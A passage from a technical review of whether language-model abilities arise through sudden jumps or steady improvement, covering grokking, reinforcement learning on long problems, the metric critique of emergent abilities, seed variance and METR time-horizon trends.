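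They also found that the routes different texts took through OLMoE became more alike after the loss on those texts had settled. In every layer, OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The growing similarity could mean that the model was replacing separate solutions with common ones. The measure of route similarity also closely tracked test performance.

However, the method may make the jumps look sharper than they are. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the snapshot from which the model consistently answered them correctly, and mainly studied questions it had mastered by the end of training. Accuracy within each group therefore has to reach 100% at the snapshot that defines the group, whatever the mechanism. Ten snapshots are also too few to distinguish a jump from a fairly quick rise. Li and colleagues did not test what happens when the shared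 routes are removed or supplied early.

Gopalani and Hu checked two other language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, for the symptoms that accompany plateaus in small transformers. Early in training, the models' internal states for different tokens were nearly identical, and Pythia often repeated one token. In OLMo-2, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Large models therefore have these symptoms too, but at the very beginning of training, so the symptoms don't show that later abilities arrive suddenly.

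### Are these abstractions in the planning sense?

Models can reuse both the addition circuit and the induction head on many problems. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the addition circuit embodies a general principle while the induction head doesn't. An induction head is more like a fixed routine that works wherever its conditions hold. Larger models may have more abstract induction heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which contribute to in-context learning on tasks about relations between items.

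A transformer passes each input through the same layers whether it has memorised the answer or computes it, so the number of steps per answer stays the same and neither circuit shortens a search. The solution as a whole gets smaller, because one circuit replaces thousands of stored answers. DreamCoder's compression rule is a closer comparison than Korf's macro table, because weight decay similarly favours a circuit once there are so many training pairs that memorising them all would take larger weights. This would explain why Power and colleagues' networks generalised sooner with more data.

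It also means that modular addition can't show whether the gain from an abstraction grows with problem length, since every problem is a single sum. Induction heads provide a partial test. Before they formed, the predictions of Olsson and colleagues' models largely stopped improving after about 50 tokens of context. Afterwards, the predictions kept improving beyond that point, so the gain was larger with more text. But a longer text gives the model more information for one prediction, whereas a longer problem requires more correct steps in a row.

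## Plateaus and jumps in reinforcement learning on long problems

The networks in the previous section learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model has no solution to copy, so it has to find one by trial and error, and an automatic check scores only the final answer. This is the language model training method closest to planning, and as in planning, the number of possible attempts grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

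### Why long problems give almost no signal

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right half the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it solves a five-step problem in 3% of attempts and a twenty-step problem in about one attempt in a million. In general, its success rate is s^L, where s is its accuracy per step and L is the number of steps.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such rare successes affect training. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of 16 attempts, about 40% of groups contain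 a success on the five-step problem, but only one in 65,000 does on the twenty-step problem.

The signal could return because the model became more accurate at each step or because it learned to do several steps as one. Only learning to combine steps would be an abstraction in the planning sense, but the score could jump either way.

### From 0% to 100% on one family of puzzles

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested whether a model can get past this barrier. Their collection of programming problems, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape, and the model has to write a small program that accepts or rejects the robot based on its tape. The program has only two kinds of working instruction. One removes the first colour from the tape and uses it to choose the next instruction,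 and the other adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and the puzzles, so the model can't have seen them before.

In the family called HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it in several ways:

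| Training | Result on HAS puzzles |
|---|---|
| Reward only for passing every test | No progress |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 steps, with full success below 0.01% |
| Share of tests first, then only full success | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then an abrupt climb to nearly 100% |
| Basic puzzles, then the REGEX family, then HAS | Near-complete mastery |
| Basic puzzles, then the COMPR family, then HAS | Stays low |

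The warm-up in the third row works because a program that handles most tapes gets a higher reward than one that handles few, so the model can improve even when no program is fully correct. The warm-up can't replace the stricter reward, but it gets the model to the point where it occasionally writes a fully correct program. After the jump, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 processors, so anyone watching the score would have seen almost no progress for more than a day.

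The model was probably still learning during the plateau. It made 768 attempts per step, or about 346,000 in 450 steps, so even a success rate of 0.01% would have given it about 35 correct programs to learn from. Sun and colleagues call the pattern grokking. In supervised grokking, the network has already fitted its training data when the plateau begins, but here the training score itself stays near zero.

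The experiments in the last two rows of the table come close to supplying an abstraction early. REGEX and COMPR puzzles are about equally difficult, but REGEX puzzles also require the program to detect patterns, while COMPR puzzles require it to read the tape as a binary number and test its size. So practice on hard puzzles in general doesn't explain the success. The model seems to have carried over something about matching patterns, although the scores don't show what.

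Warm-up failed on a harder family, PREPEND. The share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the plateau on HAS. Reusing the model's earlier successes in training brought the jump forward but slowed the climb afterwards. Showing the model which tests it had failed also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable.

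The pattern recurred in three other experiments. Performance jumped on HAS for Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family. Qwen3-4B's performance jumped on REGEX, then collapsed with further training. Qwen3-4B also showed a jump on a more practical task, writing programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. It could already solve a few of these problems, so it needed no warm-up, and its success rate rose from near zero to 70% around step 200.

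Sun and colleagues used the bouncing-ball task to test how well the model's new skill carried over to other problems. They had trained the model on six features separately, such as a rotating container, a moving container and gravity. On new problems of the same difficulty, it wrote fully correct programs 70–85% of the time. Its success rate fell to 50–75% one difficulty level up, 15–50% two levels up and single digits three levels up. On problems that combined two features, it succeeded 60–70% of the time, up from almost never before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution, such as special starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever.

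The success with combined features suggests that the model had learned reusable parts, but combining such parts may be easier in programming than elsewhere. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study that Sun also led, found much weaker transfer in mathematics. After training, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can often combine two features by merging their code, whereas combining two mathematical skills may take a new idea.

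### When to expect a plateau and when a smooth climb

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically when such plateaus should occur. Its simplified transformer starts from one of d possible states and has to apply L moves given in its prompt, like working out the state of a puzzle after L turns. Each move has a label, and the model initially can't match labels to steps. It can already apply any single move almost perfectly because Huang and colleagues fix that part of the network in advance, so it only has to learn which move to look up at each step. The reward depends only on the final state.

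The model's progress comes down to a margin, Δ: how much more probability it gives to the correct next state than to an unrelated wrong one. Apart from lucky guesses, its success rate is about Δ^L, and the strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

The first factor suppresses the signal from long problems until the model is reliable at each step. The second makes the signal fade once there is little left to learn. For problems of 5 and 45 steps, the formula gives:

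| Margin Δ | Success, 5 steps | Signal, 5 steps | Success, 45 steps | Signal, 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.016 | 3 × 10^−14 | 1 × 10^−14 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.059 | 0.9% | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.010 | 64% | 0.006 |

At a margin of 0.5, the short problems give about a trillion times as much signal as the long ones. A model that trained only on 45-step problems would be stuck, but one that also trained on short problems could use them to raise its margin until the long problems became learnable. (The table simplifies slightly, because the model has more moves to confuse on a longer problem and so has a lower margin there.)

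Huang and colleagues therefore study a mixture of lengths, each R times the one before. They measure the plateau from the point where the model solves 99% of problems of one length to the point where it solves 1% of the next. When R is large, the plateau lasts about

(L_max / η) × d^(C − 1)

training steps. Here L_max is the longest problem length, η is the size of each training step, and C is the length up to which the theory guarantees that the model can learn from final answers alone. When R is moderate, the plateau lasts at most about

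(L_max / η) × d^(CR/(C + R) − 1).

Both expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The plateau grows as a power of the number of states, with a smaller exponent when neighbouring lengths are closer together. With 100 states, C = 4 and time measured in units of L_max/η, the plateau lasts a million units when R is large and under five when R is 2. In both cases, the rise from 1% to 99% takes at most about as many units as the longer problem has steps. For a twenty-step problem, that is at most about 20 units, which looks like a sudden jump after a plateau of a million units but like part of a steady climb after a plateau of under five.

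The difference arises because problems give less training signal as the model masters them. If the next problems are much longer, the model has to become almost perfect on the shorter ones before the longer ones give any usable signal, and by then the shorter ones give hardly any. If the next problems are only moderately longer, they start to give a usable signal while the model is still learning from the shorter ones. Huang and colleagues call this a relay.

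The experiments support the plateau more clearly than the jump. With 96 states, a small network trained on problems of lengths 5, 15 and 45 progressed from each length to the next. When it was trained only on lengths 5 and 35, its performance on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the whole run, although these are shorter than the 45-step problems in the first mixture.

Huang and colleagues also trained two language models to multiply numbers, with a reward only for the exact product. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it practised only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it practised only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. When the training mixture had small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the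 previous one. Mixtures with larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, produced long plateaus, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. Difficulty grows faster than length, because schoolbook multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 36 for two six-digit numbers.

This theory is a serious rival to the abstraction hypothesis because it produces a jump in the score without the model forming any macro. The model has the single-step skill from the start and still takes all L steps after the jump. It does learn a reusable rule for looking up moves, which works on problems of every length, but the rule doesn't reduce the number of decisions. The gain is also larger on longer problems, as the abstraction hypothesis predicts.

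The same explanation might apply to the HAS puzzles if the model's accuracy on each step of a program was rising during the plateau. However, Huang and colleagues vary only problem length and leave out planning and search. They note that real problems can also be hard because they need rarer skills.

### Macros that form without a jump

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a task that let them see macros form. The model must reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by applying replacement rules. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers first trained a transformer on single rules. They then rewarded it only for ending on the right letter and limited how much it could write. On the harder problems, a solution that used one rule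 at a time would exceed the limit.

The model learned to combine rules into macros, in Korf's sense. For example, it began to turn "bae" directly into "a". Early in training, successful solutions used mostly single rules. Macros became more common from about step 5,000 and overtook single rules around step 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had used earlier in training, so it had built up a stable set rather than finding shortcuts by chance each time.

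These macros let the model solve much harder problems. Before this training, it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts at each, and afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. GRPO's advantage over a simpler training method was also largest on the hardest problems. The simpler method trained the model to copy every successful attempt in full, including any invalid step that happened not to matter, so the model learned many false shortcuts. GRPO also uses failed attempts, which discourages the steps that are common in them.

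The success rate rose gradually, with no obvious jump as macros formed. The published curves average three runs, which may hide some steepness, as with DreamCoder, but the macros also spread over thousands of training steps. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the score can also jump without a macro. The presence or absence of a jump therefore doesn't establish whether a model has formed macros.

The writing limit made macros necessary, but most language-model training doesn't. Abdulsalam and colleagues still found similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B when it had to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before, and its macros worked with new variables.

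### New strategies or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether results like these are typical. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known sceptical study, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

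Training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is over 99%. If, after training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other, both scores become 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve. The original model could already solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved, and it assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. It also gave valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it answered correctly, so it was not just guessing. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its scores however many attempts it was allowed.

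The evidence on the other side mostly comes from tasks where the original model fails. DELTA is one example, and Sun and colleagues cite another, ProRL, in which prolonged training expanded what a model could do on letter puzzles it had been poor at. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model single operations on strings of text, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model learned to combine operations when it practised on simple combinations, but not when it practised only on single operations. The skill extended to more complex combinations and to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. They argue that the sceptical pass@k results hold only where the original model already succeeds fairly often, which leaves little room for a new skill to appear.

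Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in principle nothing it writes after training is new. Yue and colleagues recognise this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. Korf's macros weren't new in that sense either, since a blind search would eventually have tried them all. They were valuable because the solver no longer had to search for them. Similarly, a solution that a model finds once in a million attempts is practically unavailable until training makes it common.

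Researchers also disagree about the facts. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) taught a small model two methods for arithmetic puzzles, working forwards and working backwards. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on longer puzzles from 47% to 96%, mainly because the model learned which method suits which puzzle. It learned this within about 40 training steps, so a score can also rise quickly when a model merely selects among methods it already has. A model that knew only the backward method stayed at 12% on the puzzles that suit the forward one.

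Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to solve linked puzzles. If the model had seen worked examples with two linked puzzles, reinforcement learning extended its ability to chains of three to five. Without such examples, the model made no progress, even though it could solve each puzzle separately. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes reconciling the conflicting results by measuring, before training, whether a model can carry out each step separately and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it does both, training mainly makes success more frequent. If it can do the steps but hardly ever produces a full solution, it has to learn to combine them. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In experiments with three small models, Qu found that mastering every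 step wasn't enough when no complete solution appeared during training. Training on a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains. Conflicting results could therefore come from differences in how often the models produce a full solution.

Other recent work fits this account. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% for one trained on single problems. Before each round of reinforcement learning, Cai and colleagues gave models a few problems at the edge of their ability, along with a stronger model's solutions. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models became able to solve more problems, but they didn't discover the missing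 ideas by themselves.

On competition mathematics, the gain from reinforcement learning seems to come from a small number of token choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran an original model and its trained version side by side on 120 problems. The original model wrote the text, but the trained model chose the next token wherever their preferences differed. Training had raised pass@1 from 10% to 19%, and changing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of that gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. A method that exaggerated the original model's preferences recovered none of the gain on these problems, so sharpening in that narrow sense doesn't explain it.

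The mixture of the two models also solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts (67.5% against 61.4%), which suggests that the trained model had lost some useful variety. The solutions also got longer, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,500, whereas a set of macros like the one in the letter-replacement task would tend to shorten them. The training seems to have worked more like better search guidance than like new macros, with most of the benefit coming from a few decisions about which step to take next.

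## Jumps between model sizes, and what scoring and averaging do to them

Researchers who compare finished models of different sizes usually have only one score per model, much less data than a study of a single training run provides. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and large ones succeeded. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects from mathematics to law, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

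One of the cases, a test of word meaning called Word in Context, had already misled forecasters. GPT-3 performed at chance on it even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture, later beat chance.

But the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, though each had more than twice as many parameters. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be part of the reason.

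### The metric critique

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps often come from how answers are scored. Suppose a model has loss ℓ on each step of an answer, so it gets each step right with probability e^−ℓ. If errors are independent, it gets all L steps right with probability e^−ℓL. The table gives an example with 50 steps, assuming that the loss halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

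| Relative model size | Accuracy per step | Expected wrong steps | All 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 9.1 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 90% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 1.2 | 29% |

The number of wrong steps roughly halves with each row, but without partial credit, scores stay near zero until the third row. The size of the test also matters, because the smallest model solves about one problem in 22,000 and will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100.

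Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers with four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump between model sizes. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that supplied many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would be weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most BIG-Bench scores used those two metrics anyway. They tested the idea more directly by rescoring LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer,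 and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a network labelled several images in a row correctly.

A few apparent jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so there are about 88,000 combinations in which one could appear (the paper's figure is about a million).

Jumps on multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because these tests don't require a long run of correct steps. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26%. It scores zero, and a slightly better model with the two figures reversed scores one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this as a threshold on a hidden score that improves smoothly. The threshold always produces a jump on a single question, but not necessarily on a whole test. If the hidden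 scores follow a bell curve across questions, the share of questions above the threshold rises from 2% to 98% as the average hidden score rises by four standard deviations. The test score therefore jumps only if the questions are about equally hard for the model.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this critique. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought harsh scoring was an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long, exactly correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some claimed abilities are artefacts, but they don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

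The word "mirage" is also too strong in some cases. A program with a single fatal error is of little use to someone who needs it to work, so the exact-match score measures what matters to that user, and the jump in usefulness is real. The critique shows that steady underlying improvement can produce such a jump, and that someone measuring the error rate might have predicted it.

### Fewer errors or fewer steps

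A steep rise in all-or-nothing scores is weak evidence for a new abstraction, because greater accuracy on each step can also cause it. On a 50-step problem, a model that gets 90% of steps right succeeds 0.5% of the time. If it still takes all 50 steps but gets 99% of them right, it succeeds 61% of the time.

Suppose the model instead still gets each decision right 90% of the time but learns to do two steps as one. It now makes 25 decisions and succeeds 7% of the time, which is 14 times its earlier rate but far below the more careful model's. To match that model, it would have to reduce the 50 steps to about five decisions.

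The two routes are so similar because success depends mainly on the expected number of mistakes, which is the error rate times the number of decisions. On average, the original model makes 5 mistakes, the careful model makes 0.5, and the model with the abstraction makes 2.5. Dividing the error rate by ten has almost the same effect as dividing the number of decisions by ten.

| Steps in problem | 90% per step | 99% per step | 90% per decision, two steps at a time |
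|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 59% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% | 7% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 0.5% |

Plotting success against length isn't enough to tell the routes apart. A model that takes single steps with 94.9% accuracy would match the last column at every even length, because 0.949² is about 0.90. The two models differ on one-step problems, where the abstraction can't help. The single-step model gets 94.9% of these right, while the model with the abstraction still gets 90%.

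A learned abstraction should produce two further signs. If it covers only certain sequences of steps, it should help on problems that contain them but not on other problems of the same length. If the model writes out its work, the solutions should also get shorter, as they did when macros formed in the letter-replacement task.

For GPT-3's arithmetic, the evidence favours the first route. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted that accuracy on longer answers would follow from accuracy on one-token answers, falling by a roughly constant factor with each extra token, and the results roughly matched. This leaves little for an abstraction to explain, although the match is imperfect and the tokens of an answer aren't the same as the steps of a calculation.

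### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Later work has found jumps that don't depend on harsh scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the correct option all began to improve only once the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain level.

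The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. It points to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Testing the abstraction hypothesis requires an answer to that question, so showing that a jump persists under a smoother metric is only a first step.

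Smooth improvement isn't the norm either. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the models' general text prediction got better. The other 28 aren't all jumps, because they include tasks where larger models did worse, where scores rose and fell, or where there was no visible trend.

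The shape of the curve also depended on the experimental setup. Scores on a test called CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies used the same training text but differed in, for example, model architecture and the number of answer choices. A jump on one version of a test may therefore not appear on another.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

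Most scaling plots show a single training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers 200 times at each size, varying the random seeds that set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, some networks could handle the longer numbers and others mostly failed, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, and so did the average score. The most common score jumped when successes began to outnumber failures. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a smooth or an abrupt curve from the same experiment by picking seeds.

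A plot of single runs can easily mislead. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next size up. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a threshold between the two sizes. There is a 32% chance that both models get the same result, and a 4% chance that the larger one does worse.

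The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored them by the loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure that changes continuously, so the scoring had not created the split. This finding complicates both sides of the dispute. Each network had either learned to add longer numbers or not, as believers in emergence would expect, but the size at which this happened was partly luck.

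There was also a real threshold. No network with fewer than three layers, or fewer than two attention heads per layer, succeeded. As soon as networks reached that size, a separate group of successful runs appeared. This minimum was smaller than the size at which a typical run learns the skill, and a plot of single runs would tend to show the larger size.

Zhao and colleagues took models from the open Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions with 80 random seeds, because repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into one group that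 stayed near zero and another that reached 25% or more. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or higher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level on every run with only 10% MMLU questions.

This experiment shows that the split can occur in a real language model, but it involves relearning a lost skill in small models. How much luck affects the largest models is unknown.

### Many small skills with a smooth sum

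The smooth fall in a model's overall loss may be the sum of many abrupt gains. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills help with many more predictions than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

Suppose the skill ranked k-th helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on predictions that need a later one. The shares of all the later skills add up to an amount proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, so its avoidable loss falls as N^−α. Researchers find this kind of smooth curve when they plot loss against model size.

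Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 versions of the hidden-position task that Barak and colleagues used, with some versions much more common in the training data than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia family, the average loss fell by about 6% with each doubling of size. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual cases by supposing that these tokens depend on many skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a sharp curve with one skill and a smooth curve with many. They acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run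 at each size.

They also looked for the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights mattered for predicting them. Many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, which is within the large margin of error. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

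### When a task needs several skills

When a task needs several skills, progress on one can be invisible until the others are learned, as in Singh and colleagues' model of induction heads. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied this in image generators that drew simple shapes (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023). They trained a generator on four combinations of shape, colour and size, then asked it for a small blue triangle, which differed from all four in at least two of these properties.

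The generator suddenly began to draw it correctly around the 40th pass through the training data. Its accuracy was the product of the probabilities that the shape, the colour and the size were right. This product had stayed low because the generator learned to change colour last. An average of the three probabilities would have suggested steady progress.

Okawa and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. If a network has probability p of learning each of n skills at any step, the probability that it has learned all of them after t steps is

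(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 1%, the network has an even chance of having one particular skill after 69 steps, all of ten skills after 269 and all of a hundred after 495. They describe the rise as sharper for tasks that need more skills. But the chance of having every skill needed takes longer to rise from 10% to 90% when there are more of them: 219 steps for one skill, 296 for ten and 306 for a hundred. The rise looks sharper because the wait before it is so much longer.

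This account depends on reusable parts, such as the generator's control of colour, which it can use in any picture. But like the fourth macro in the twelve-step example, control of colour came last and did not necessarily contribute more than the other parts. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. The pattern held only partly in an experiment with photographs of faces.

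### What it takes to move an average

As with DreamCoder, the size of a jump in the average score depends on how many tasks were missing the same part. If a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and each becomes solvable separately, each adds 0.1 percentage points to the average. An abstraction that was the last missing part of 200 tasks would add 20 points at once.

Luck is unlikely to produce a rise that large. Suppose a researcher tests eleven models of increasing size, and each task is equally likely to switch on in any of the ten gaps between them. About 100 tasks, give or take about ten, will switch on in each gap, so the benchmark score will rise by about 10 points each time. Even a 13-point rise would be unusual.

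A jump in the average therefore suggests that many tasks had something in common. The most interesting possibility is that they all use the same part of the model. But their scores can also jump together because one model is much larger than the last, or because the tasks depend on different skills that happen to be about equally common in the training text. To distinguish the first explanation from the other two, researchers would need to find the shared part and show that removing it lowers the scores on all those tasks.

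Even a widely shared part needn't be an abstraction that helps solve problems. Wei and colleagues found the jump on MMLU striking because it could mean that answering questions on a wide range of topics requires a certain scale. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU to learning the multiple-choice format. Every question uses that format, so a model that can't handle it does badly in all 57 subjects, whatever it knows. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes that the jumps were most pronounced in social science and the humanities, whereas a shortcut through long calculations would be expected to help most in other subjects.

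Many tests also include examples in the prompt. Krakauer and colleagues cite an argument that supposedly emergent abilities arise because larger models get predictably better at learning from such examples and are later trained to follow instructions. This improvement could raise scores on many unrelated tasks at about the same model size.

However, a model can form an important new abstraction even when its average score rises smoothly. Suppose 200 tasks need the same abstraction, but the model has the other skills required for only 30 of them. The benchmark score rises by 3 points when the abstraction forms. The model starts solving the other 170 tasks later, one or a few at a time, as it picks up the other skills they need, and the average score doesn't show that these later gains also depend on the abstraction.

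## Whether frontier AI progress has jumped

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, calls a jump over calendar time a discontinuity. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a score has been rising by 6 points a year and a new model adds 12 at once, the discontinuity is two years.

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), AI Impacts measured progress this way in historical technologies, including ships, bridges, explosives and superconductors. Ten events each brought more than 100 years' worth of progress at once on at least one measure, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain discontinuities. The first nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth of progress in explosive power per kilogram. Very large jumps do happen, but we can't infer how often from this study,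 because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped.

### Two measures of the frontier

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. METR then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

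Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They found that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

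The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. Some of METR's human times come from only a few attempts, and others are estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3 without changing the doubling time. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

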